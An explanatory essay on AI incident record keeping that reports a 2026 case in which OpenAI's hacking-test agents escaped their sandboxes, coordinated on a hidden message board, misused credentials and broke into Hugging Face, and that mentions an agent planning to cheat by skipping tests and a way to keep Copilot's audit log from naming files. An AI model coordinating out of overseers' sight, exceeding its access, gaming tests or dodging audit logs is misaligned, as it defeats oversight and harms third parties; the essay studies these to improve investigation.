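# Keeping records of AI systems before an incident: how warning signs are scattered, lost and preserved

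## What counts as a precursor, and why records must exist beforehand

Record keeping for AI systems means storing a system's inputs, its outputs and the changes people made to it, so that someone can later work out why it failed. The records include automatic logs, test notes, outage tickets and staff messages. Serious failures have often left traces in these records well in advance, but different people held different parts of the evidence. Whether investigators can connect them depends largely on choices people made before the failure, when nobody knew which records would matter.

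In an invented case, a school caterer reorders ingredients through an AI agent, a system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools. One night the agent buys a cheap flour blend that contains ground almonds, and a pupil with a nut allergy ends up in hospital. Investigators want the kitchen manager's prompt, the product listing that the supplier's website returned to the agent, and the record of a configuration change from three weeks earlier, when an engineer at the software vendor shortened the agent's instructions and cut a line about rejecting products with no allergen information. Three different companies are responsible for these records. The AI provider deletes prompts after thirty days, the supplier corrected its listing the next morning, and the vendor saved the new instructions over the old ones. There had also been a warning ten days before the purchase, when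 a cook at another school noticed that a delivery of flour had no allergen label, sent it back and complained. The vendor's support desk, which didn't know about the engineer's change, closed the ticket as a supplier's data error.

### Incidents, hazards, near misses and precursors

Many AI incident databases and researchers borrow their definitions from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to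 an incident. Near misses, which could have led to an incident but did not, count as hazards. By these definitions, the almond flour is an incident, the flour that the cook sent back is a near miss, and the shortened instructions were a hazard from the day the engineer saved them.

Some definitions of an incident include events that caused no harm. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents. In their scheme, a hazard is a condition inside the system. It becomes a "situation" once the system interacts with the outside world, and a situation can lead to either a near miss or a harm event. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and point out that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also admits "near harm" events.

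US guidance from October 2026 departs further. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, covers "super intelligence" (SI), the label that federal agencies have used for artificial intelligence since an executive order that September. Its central term is the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls, whether or not they cause harm. An action that an attacker induced, for instance by hiding commands in a web page, counts as instructed and is therefore excluded. A near miss is an occurrence that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The flour purchase would be an incident for the OECD but probably not a control incident, since the agent kept to its instructions. An agent that escapes a test environment without causing damage is a control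 incident under the US guidance but at most a hazard for the OECD.

The OECD's dividing line is more useful for record keeping, because most near misses don't draw the attention that harm does. There are many harmless cases to learn from. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events. Of the 336 in which an agent built on generative AI acted, 81 (24%) involved actual harm. That share reflects what the registry collects, which includes many research demonstrations and disclosures of security flaws, so it doesn't measure how often agents in use cause harm.

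"Precursor" comes from engineering, where its meaning is also unsettled. The US National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004), written for a workshop on the subject, limits the word to events in the chain that ends in the accident, while acknowledging that some people include shifts in an organisation's culture or events outside it. *Understanding Accident Precursors*, a chapter in the same volume, uses the word more loosely for something that has some, but not all, of the ingredients of something worse. The narrow sense includes the engineer's edit but excludes the cook's complaint, which caused nothing, even though the complaint was the best chance anyone had of finding the edit. A precursor is therefore better understood as any event, observation or change before an incident that helped to cause it or signalled that it was coming. People can identify a hazard in advance,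 but something becomes a precursor only once an incident has followed, so it is hard to decide beforehand what to keep.

### The parts of an agent and the records they leave

An agent is built around a model, a trained network that produces text or other output from its input. The model's instructions include the system prompt, a text that the developer attaches to every use. Scaffolding is the software that assembles the model's inputs, handles its outputs and connects it to tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment account.

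*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), a framework for tracing causes, gives examples of the different ways each part can fail. OpenAI's GPT-4o model became excessively flattering after an April 2025 update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A coding agent may leave a bug in place because faulty scaffolding does not pass on all the error messages. One agent with remote command-line access to a user's computer altered the system until the machine no longer worked. An investigator can rarely identify the faulty part from the bad output alone.

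Records arise at four stages of a system's life, usually in different departments. During training, engineers leave notes on data, feedback and settings, including odd results they meant to revisit. Evaluation produces scores and transcripts, which are ordered logs of single agent runs. A transcript can contain information that the score doesn't. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI evaluation in which the agent's reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, contained a strategy for cheating by skipping tests of the code. During internal use, staff try the system on the company's own work and tend to leave tickets and chat messages. Public deployment produces user complaints, filter alerts and activity logs, which record the inputs and outputs of the model and its surrounding software. These records are spread across the AI provider, the firms that build on its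 model and the users.

Perset and Aranda note that hazards can be present at any of these stages, and development can do harm before a system is widely deployed. Records that begin at the public launch therefore leave out much of the relevant history.

### Barry Turner's incubation period

The British sociologist Barry Turner argued that disasters have a long and largely unnoticed prehistory. He studied the public inquiries into three disasters in a 1976 article and developed the argument in his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). The retrospective *Barry Turner* sets out the sequence. An organisation starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and precautions that match them. During the incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate while people overlook or misread them. A precipitating event exposes what has accumulated, the disaster follows, rescuers improvise, and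 the organisation revises its beliefs. The three disasters in the article had been incubating for years. Turner thought the last error in such cases was relatively unimportant, because so much else had to be in place for it to do so much damage.

Turner gave several reasons why people miss warning signs. They hold rigid beliefs, which include a habit of dismissing complaints from outsiders, and "decoy" problems absorb their attention while a larger one grows. Information gets lost in complicated situations. Precautions go out of date, so nobody remarks on breaches of them. People are also reluctant to fear the worst. At least three of these problems occurred at the caterer's vendor. It dismissed an outsider, the supplier's sloppy data served as a decoy because it was a real fault and easy to blame, and the two employees who each knew half the story had no reason to talk. Turner also thought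 power played a role, since influential groups get to specify which hazards an organisation recognises.

Strictly, the incubation period includes only events that people did not notice or misunderstood. A warning that someone understood but handled badly is a different failure, and better records would do less to prevent it. Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, learned from Turner that an investigator must find out how knowledge was distributed in the organisation before the event. Vaughan found that competition, NASA's structure and its regulatory environment had all affected who received which information and how they interpreted it. Without dated records, an investigator has to reconstruct this from what people remember.

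Sometimes the right information is somewhere no decision-maker would look. An essay in LSE's *Special Issue on Close Calls* (2010) observes that undertakers can notice an unusual pattern of deaths sooner than government departments do. In AI, signs of trouble may lie with partner companies, cloud providers and downstream developers, and according to Sidhu and colleagues none of them can see everything. Unlike mature high-risk industries, AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses.

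Turner's evidence has a weakness that affects every account of missed warnings. The sociologist Charles Perrow called accident investigations "left censored", meaning that they examine systems that failed and ignore similar systems that did not. If the caterer's agent had bought two hundred products with a blank allergen field and all but two had been harmless, it would be much less obvious that the cook's complaint should have alarmed anybody.

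### Hindsight bias

The main objection to the idea of precursors is that signs look clear only to people who know how things ended. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter wrote of Pearl Harbor that "after the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear", but that beforehand it is obscure and has conflicting meanings.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, tested whether being told how an event ended makes that ending seem more likely. Students in Israel read a short account of an obscure event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some were given no ending, while others were told that one of the four had happened, which was usually false. In all 24 comparisons, students who were told an ending rated it as more likely than those who were not, by 10.8 percentage points on average.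 When people were asked to answer as if they did not know the ending, the gap was still 9.2 points.

Later evidence is more mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replication attempts, lists one success, from 2021 with 890 participants, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports average estimates of about 61% in hindsight and 50% in foresight, but participants who gave a hindsight estimate first could then lower it to roughly the foresight level. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated an outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable once they learned it, but their memory of what they had expected shifted towards it. Fischhoff describes the same shift in people who made predictions about President Nixon's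 trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972 and later tried to recall those predictions. The idea that everything looks inevitable afterwards may be overstated, but the distortion of memory matters most here, because investigators rely on memory when there is no record.

The objection is a good reason not to judge the support desk harshly, and Turner himself warned against judging decision-makers by what hindsight reveals. But it does not justify giving up on precursors, because an organisation's most direct defence against hindsight bias is to make records before the outcome is known. A ticket from ten days before the purchase shows what the cook reported and how the support desk interpreted it, and knowledge of the pupil's allergy cannot have influenced either.

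Staff should log by default, ordinary runs included, because they may not recognize beforehand which facts will matter. In one of Fischhoff's groups, students also rated how relevant each of twelve facts was to the result of the war. The fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" ranked second from last among students who weren't told the outcome, but first among those who believed the British had won. A record keeper who saved only the facts that seemed relevant at the time might well have discarded it. Logging by default also partly answers Perrow's point, because with the harmless purchases on file, an investigator can count how often the same sign appeared and nothing happened.

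Keeping records by default matters most for near misses, because people see less need to investigate when little harm was done. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) gave 212 people accounts of hospital incidents that differed only in what happened to the patient. On a five-point scale, participants rated the importance of investigating at 4.09 when the patient suffered little or no harm and at 4.73 when the patient died. They also held the staff more responsible when the patient died. Patient safety experts showed the same tendencies, but less strongly. If AI companies react in the same way, a near miss such as the flour returned to the supplier may prompt no investigation, and its records may be routinely deleted.

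### Keeping records, monitoring and reporting

Monitoring means watching a system as it runs to catch trouble early. Sidhu and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include preserving the context that explains incidents as well as detecting them. Both tasks use much of the same data, but an organisation can do one without the other. For example, a filter may block a dangerous output without saving any record of it, or a complete log may go unread for a year. NIST, NSA and CISA likewise place monitoring, evidence collection and notification in separate stages. Records are most valuable when monitoring has failed, which happens often. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

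Incident reporting means telling a regulator, a public database, affected customers or others about an incident after it happens. A report can include only information that somebody kept. Public databases rely on news articles and voluntary submissions, and Ezell and colleagues found that the main ones lack the activity logs, system details and tool information that would reveal causes. Companies have more information than they publish, including records like the cook's ticket. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), by the founder of the AI Incident Database, calls such records "incident analogues". They include user complaints and bug reports, which firms collect without labelling them as harms.

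*From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), on AI agents in the earth sciences, catalogues failures in four systems that its authors' group built between 2023 and 2026. The catalogue includes a failure only if someone recorded it at the time or could trace it to a particular session, log, saved code change or published item. It therefore omits failures that left no such trace, even those that might have been instructive.

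## How warning signs were scattered before the Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident has an unusually full public record. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report that dates many of the events to the minute. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an outside analysis the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Signs of trouble had been building up since the spring, and OpenAI staff saw some of them on at least three occasions before the break-in.

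OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that often had no internet access. The agents installed software from a package server, a shared store of programs that OpenAI hosted on its research network. Most agents had separate tasks and OpenAI intended to keep them apart, but many used the same server with the same login details.

### April and May: notes on a package server

The earliest known sign is a file that an agent wrote to the server on 20 April. On 8 May, during a training run, another agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from documents on Google Drive, which it could not open without internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to get online but failed, and left a file on the server while trying. On 12 May, an agent in a different training run needed a missing protein database file and left a note on the server asking other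 agents to upload a copy. From 13 May, other agents found notes like this and added their own, using the server as a message board.

OpenAI does not name anyone who noticed a problem at this stage, and there was little to notice. The agents had permission to use the server and could leave notes there without exploiting a security flaw. Impossible tasks were also unremarkable, since OpenAI says faults and misconfigurations are hard to avoid in training runs of this size. The information was in the transcripts of the runs and the files on the server, which nobody had a reason to compare. Much of it survived, and in August OpenAI could still quote the note of 12 May and some of the reasoning the agent produced before writing it.

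On 26 May agents reached the internet, partly because of information on the message board. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. This is the first point in OpenAI's account where people, rather than files, held the information. The account doesn't say which team it was, how the team interpreted what it saw or whom it told. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that the wider implications "were not yet understood" when the company dealt with the server in July. The team's observation must have survived in writing or in somebody's memory, because OpenAI could cite it three months later.

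The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes the company as having known in late May, but strictly only one team knew. A lawyer or regulator could reasonably ask whether that counts as the company knowing, but for preventing the next incident, it matters more that the knowledge stayed within that team.

Different records contained another warning sign, from 26 May. Agents in an unrelated research project found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has found no evidence that this contributed to the July incident, but its agents were already using other people's credentials on Hugging Face more than six weeks before the break-in. It is unclear whether the team that noticed forbidden internet access saw any of this.

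### Late June and early July: two security alarms

On 11 June OpenAI started training a new, "highly persistent" experimental model, according to programmer Simon Willison's timeline from the company's August talk at the Black Hat security conference. Agents running this model could read what earlier agents had left on the server, and later did most of the damage.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, gained administrator access to the package server and created their own accounts. METR obtained the transcript of the agent that OpenAI believes got this access first. In its reasoning trace, which METR had to paraphrase, the agent observed that agents with different tasks had made a bulletin board and were trying to help one another. The log therefore contained a plain description of the problem about two weeks before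 the break-in. OpenAI had monitors that read reasoning traces, but did not run them on these evaluations.

The next day a security monitoring tool raised an alarm about suspicious scanning inside the research network. The responders traced it to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using the package server as an improvised message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but they may have thought the test explained the alarm, since a hacking test should produce activity that looks like hacking. The responders do not appear to have found the new administrator accounts. OpenAI does not mention anyone discovering them before 5 July. The surviving record includes the alarm, the responders' conclusions and at least one transcript.

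Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server, and it stopped working. Outages on busy servers are routine, but the responders who investigated this one on 5 July found an unauthorised account and altered settings. They concluded that the server had been compromised at administrator level, so they took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software, and on 7 July the evaluations resumed on a rebuilt server.

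This response was mostly sound for a compromised server, but it didn't address the agents' weeks of secret cooperation because the leaders in charge didn't know about the message board. The late-May team had seen an agent use it. More surprisingly, security responders had correctly identified it eight days earlier. OpenAI doesn't explain why that finding didn't reach the people who handled the outage.

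The rebuild also cleared the agents' messages from the working server before the people in charge had heard of them. OpenAI calls this a side effect. Replacing a compromised machine is normal practice, and nothing suggests that anyone wanted to destroy evidence. The responders preserved the old disks, which is probably one reason OpenAI could later reconstruct what happened in May and June. Without those disks, much of this history might rest on the transcripts alone.

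The habit persisted after the messages were cleared. The new model had trained while the board was available, and on 8 July its agents built another board.

### How two companies matched their evidence

METR estimates that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board by 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not notice the break-in, which lasted from 11 to 13 July.

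Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. When a security alarm on 19 July led OpenAI's responders to another ExploitGym run, they at first had no reason to connect it with Hugging Face's announcement.

The two companies connected their evidence on 20 July. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service, and OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. Each company had held half of the evidence for four days, and they could connect it because both had kept a few identical strings of characters. OpenAI disclosed its role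 on 21 July.

### Why nobody put the signs together

Almost every sign had an ordinary explanation that was at least partly true. An agent had been given a broken task, a hacking test set off a security alarm, a busy server crashed, and a vendor's software had a flaw. The software flaw fits Barry Turner's idea of a decoy problem well. It was real and urgent, and once the responders had blocked it, they had a natural point to stop investigating.

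The staff who could have supplied a better explanation worked in different teams. OpenAI acknowledges that some agent behaviour doesn't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it may take specialists in security, safety, alignment and the later stages of training. A security responder would hardly consider a note on a package server a breach when the agent had permission to write there, while a researcher may see the same note as a curious result of training. Neither would be wrong or have an obvious reason to contact the other.

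Since the incident, OpenAI has been writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A rule like that might have reversed the decision of 27 June. It would have helped less in late May, when nobody had raised an alarm, although the planned escalation triggers include unauthorised coordination between agents.

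The evidence was also in separate systems. The agents' reasoning was in transcripts, their notes were on the package server, the alarms were in a security tool, and other material was with an outside service and at Hugging Face. Because many agents shared one set of login details, the server's access records alone could not show which agent had done what. Monitoring was also uneven, as OpenAI had concentrated on reading the reasoning traces of coding agents its own staff used and paid less attention to research workloads. It now says it is setting a common minimum for security monitoring across its research environments.

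Some of this looks obvious only in hindsight, since OpenAI's investigators searched millions of agent runs for relevant behaviour after they knew what had happened. Hindsight also affects OpenAI's claim that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company improved its monitoring with the incident in mind, so the comparison probably makes the monitors look better than they are. OpenAI also gives no figure for false alarms.

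Hindsight distorts our view of 27 June much less, because the responders described the message board correctly at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Better records might have helped with the first notes in May, which apparently nobody saw. On 27 June people had the facts but misjudged their importance. A record could still have made their finding available on 5 July, when somebody else might have judged it differently.

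### What the outside investigators received

On 29 July METR reached an agreement with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together. OpenAI set the period to be investigated as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) wrongly gives it as 7 to 13 July, though almost all the material the investigators saw dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the earlier events in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and the quality of its own investigation and planned remedies.

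The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They began with about 80 transcripts. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 others, for a total of about 285, along with the full contents of the July message board. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of particular flaws or of Hugging Face's web address.

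To find out how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and concluded that the 285 transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

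For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from the relevant week that mentioned the message board's location. This brought the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and a likely source for six more. They estimate that the final set covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

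A search for known steps in an attack returns the agents that fit the existing theory of the attack, while a search for everything that touched the board also returns agents nobody had thought about. The fuller set changed the investigators' understanding as well as their numbers. They had thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was a name, usually for an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others.

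Even the larger set of transcripts had only approximate start and end times, with no times for individual actions. METR reports that OpenAI considered it infeasible to reconstruct these with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore estimated them from points where a transcript showed the time, for instance because the agent had asked its computer for the date. In about 139,000 checks against known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. More of these checks came from stretches of a transcript with many known times, so errors elsewhere may be larger.

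Other material was missing. Each agent worked in a container, a self-contained software environment. When a container reset, the agent returned to an earlier state and the latest part of its transcript was lost. The investigators estimated the loss at 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. One agent found its own messages and noted that it did not remember sending them. Some transcripts also appear to stop too early. One agent posted a message about two hours after its transcript ended.

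Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators suspect an outside process shut them down but don't know what it was. They could ask OpenAI for data but could not search its infrastructure records themselves.

They received one transcript and no messages from before the server's rebuild on 6 July. OpenAI assured them that they were not missing any critical steps, but they had no way to check this. Some records were also unreliable because the agents could affect them, which is one reason to build tamper-evident logs.

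The investigators also could not question the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and told them that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model and preserve it as evidence, but it meant that the investigators could read what the agents had done but not rerun them under different conditions, such as with a task that had a solution.

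Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credits. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a smaller part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, including a draft chart that left out a large amount of data. They also could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose, though they saw no case of this. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reported their warning that relying on AI in this way could weaken the findings.

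### The argument over scope

OpenAI presents the incident as the result of a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and agents that led one another astray. It accepts some blame for its handling of the warnings. In its technical report, it writes that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response"; in its summary for general readers, it writes that they "should have". OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, so it remains largely unclear who knew what and why they decided as they did.

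Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, welcomes some of OpenAI's practical steps but criticizes a "distinct lack of self-reflection", above all about decision making and safety culture. He finds the outside investigators' report far more revealing. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) lists the chances that OpenAI missed from late May onwards and calls the limits of the investigation "terrifying". The Next Web notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work.

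METR's investigators praise OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts during a live investigation and for inviting them back twice when they pointed out gaps. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in cases they mark in the text.

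Both views are reasonable because they concern different limits. OpenAI largely fixed the shortage of transcripts for the week of the attack, but it did not widen the questions. It chose 26 June as the starting date because, by its account, agents first gained administrator access that day. That date excluded the late-May observation. The alarm of 27 June and the outage fell within the dates, but the seven questions did not cover how staff handled them.

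The history of the missed warnings depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own account. The security company CrowdStrike helped check key findings, but as an expert retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers. METR and Redwood did not see the technical report before publication and were not tasked with confirming its claims. The account is more credible because OpenAI volunteered several embarrassing facts, including the decision of 27 June. But OpenAI's own conduct is in question, and readers can't tell which tickets or staff messages it left out.

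OpenAI was free to refuse an investigation, so a tougher agreement might have led to none. The investigators write that they were aware of this while drafting and editing. They did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge that this concern affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

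## Why records go missing

The records of the Hugging Face incident have gaps for unrelated reasons: container resets, a server rebuild and OpenAI's narrow first selection of transcripts. Such gaps look alike to someone who asks for a missing record, but a remedy for one kind often doesn't prevent another.

Some records are never made. Others are overwritten by newer data, deleted by a default rule when their retention period ends, or lost when someone cleans up the system that held them. Even when a record survives, its holder may not produce it, or it may be in a form that investigators cannot use. Some of the best evidence comes from aviation, where investigators publicly report what they could not find.

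### Records that nobody made

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can read a company's files and answer questions about them. Microsoft's audit log should name each file Copilot opens, so that the company can later check who had access to it. In July 2025 Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training firm, found a gap in this log that anyone could exploit without technical skill. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, a user only had to ask Copilot to summarize a file and leave out the link to it. Copilot then gave the summary, but the log did not record the file's name. Korman describes the log as empty, and heise online's *AI assistant* reports an empty entry, while Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an entry without the file's name.

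Korman noticed that the log was unreliable while trying to trigger it for a product test, so ordinary users could have caused the same gap by accident. He later learned that another security researcher had reported the flaw a year earlier. Microsoft rated it "important" and scheduled the full fix for 17 August. After explaining that customers did not need to install anything, it told Korman that it had no plans to disclose the problem. Office 365 for IT Pros repeated the request after the fix and found the files correctly listed.

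For anyone investigating an event from before the fix, Microsoft's silence may matter more than the fault, because a company that trusts its log will take a missing entry as a sign that nobody opened the file. If the company knew the log was incomplete, it could check the text of prompts and answers, which might show which document Copilot had summarised. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that the audit log omits this text by design, partly for privacy, but that a separate Microsoft tool for legal searches can collect it. Korman thinks the log of any organisation with Copilot licences is probably wrong, but that is a guess, since he had no count of the affected entries.

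A related fault affected records of changes to agents in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building them. In *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, Knowles (2026), who worked at the monitoring company Datadog, made a series of changes to a test agent, waited 24 hours and compared the log with Microsoft's list of events that it should contain. Four kinds of change had left no entry: removing the requirement to log in, switching off the recording of conversations, sharing the agent with other staff, and publishing a new version. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to the public, turned off its conversation log and extracted its data without leaving a record of the changes or the conversations. Knowles reports no case of anyone doing so.

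Microsoft had fixed all four by early October 2025. In November the two that an investigator would most want, the login change and the logging switch, were unreliable again, so a customer who had tested the log in October would have been wrong to trust it a month later. In March 2026 Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem.

Operators may also deliberately log only a sample of requests to save money. They often decide whether to keep a record when the request arrives, before anyone can know how it will turn out. Such a sample is fine for measuring average response times but poor for explaining a rare failure. If the school caterer's vendor had logged one order in a hundred, it would have had a 1% chance of keeping the record of the almond flour purchase, and a one in 10,000 chance of keeping both that record and the one for the near miss ten days earlier.

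A missing record can help cause an accident as well as hide its cause. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a Boeing 737-9 as Alaska Airlines flight 1282 climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries. NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the US transport accident investigator's final report, found that Boeing workers had opened the panel in the factory to redo some rivets. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which would have listed the parts taken out and the checks needed after refitting. Nobody created the record or inspected the panel, which left the factory without the four bolts that should have held it down. No one on duty from the door team said they knew who had opened it.

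Boeing's instructions for removing parts had caused compliance problems for at least ten years, and the NTSB found that the instructions were unclear and the training was insufficient. AI developers face a similar risk if a change-log entry triggers the review, because a change that an engineer doesn't log then goes unreviewed. The Boeing case doesn't show how often that happens at AI companies.

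### Recorders that overwrite themselves

The cockpit voice recorder on the same aircraft kept only the latest two hours of sound. Such recorders run for as long as the aircraft has power and, once full, record over the oldest sound, according to *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), a rule from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Alaska's manual told crews to stop the recorder after an accident by pulling a circuit breaker, if possible. The crew did not pull it, and by the time maintenance staff reached the breaker, the sound from the accident flight had been erased. The flight data recorder, which stores measurements instead of sound, had far more room and still held about 68 hours of data.

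The loss did limited damage, because the NTSB could establish the cause from the panel itself and the factory's history. But investigators could not tell whether anything besides loud noise had stopped the captain and a flight attendant from hearing each other over the interphone. An answer might have led to a recommendation about equipment or training.

Cockpit voice recorders are least useful after near misses. A crash usually cuts the power, which stops the recorder and preserves the last two hours of audio. After a near miss, the power stays on and the recorder keeps replacing old audio with new. In July 2017, an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and passed over two other aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline learned how serious the event had been, the recorder had overwritten the audio of the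 approach. Lost recordings have hampered more than 20 NTSB investigations since 2018.

Technology did not prevent airliners from keeping longer cockpit recordings. The FAA says a 25-hour recorder is well within current capabilities and costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one. New airliners must now carry 25-hour recorders. The FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, a notice from August 2026, gives operators of existing airliners until 16 May 2030 to install them.

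Software logs often work in the same way. The operator caps the size of the log, and the program drops the oldest entries once it is full, so how far back the log goes depends on how fast the system writes. A 10-gigabyte log covers 100 hours for an agent that writes 100 megabytes an hour, but only two hours if the agent gets stuck in a loop and writes 5 gigabytes an hour. A fault that makes the system write more can therefore erase the record of how the fault began. AI operators have less excuse than airlines for this loss, since they can usually add storage or copy the log elsewhere without taking an aircraft out of service.

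### Expiry and routine clean-up

The investigators also asked for Boeing's security video from September 2023, which might have helped identify who worked on the panel. Carrier Management (2024) reports that Boeing had overwritten the video months before the accident, following its standard practice of keeping footage for 30 days.

Cutting the power to a voice recorder preserves its contents, but automatic deletion continues until someone suspends the rule. Nobody had a reason to suspend the deletion rule in this case until the panel came off, after the aircraft had made about 150 flights. Default deletion limits how much of the incubation period before an accident anyone can reconstruct. If a fault takes four months to cause an accident and logs are kept for one month, the logs from the first three months are already gone when the investigation opens. AI providers also have deletion rules,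 and under zero data retention they generally don't store prompts or outputs at all.

Routine clean-up can delete records. AI agents commonly work in temporary containers, and the software that manages these containers discards them, along with any files inside, when a task ends or crashes. This helps security because the next task starts from a clean state. But unless something copies the logs out during the run, evidence of a failure can be lost.

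Automatic clean-up can mark a record for deletion because a copy is held elsewhere, as it did after a crash in Florida. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, drove through a junction in Key Largo at about 62 miles per hour. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that the car immediately uploaded a "collision snapshot", a file showing what its cameras had detected, to Tesla's servers. Once the servers had confirmed receipt, the car "unlinked" its own copy, which marked the file for deletion. The contents of such a file can stay on the chip until something writes over them, and in this case they were still there.

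### Records that a holder does not produce

For years, Tesla did not produce the server's copy either. About two months after the crash, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician downloaded some data and told him it was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the computer that held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it.

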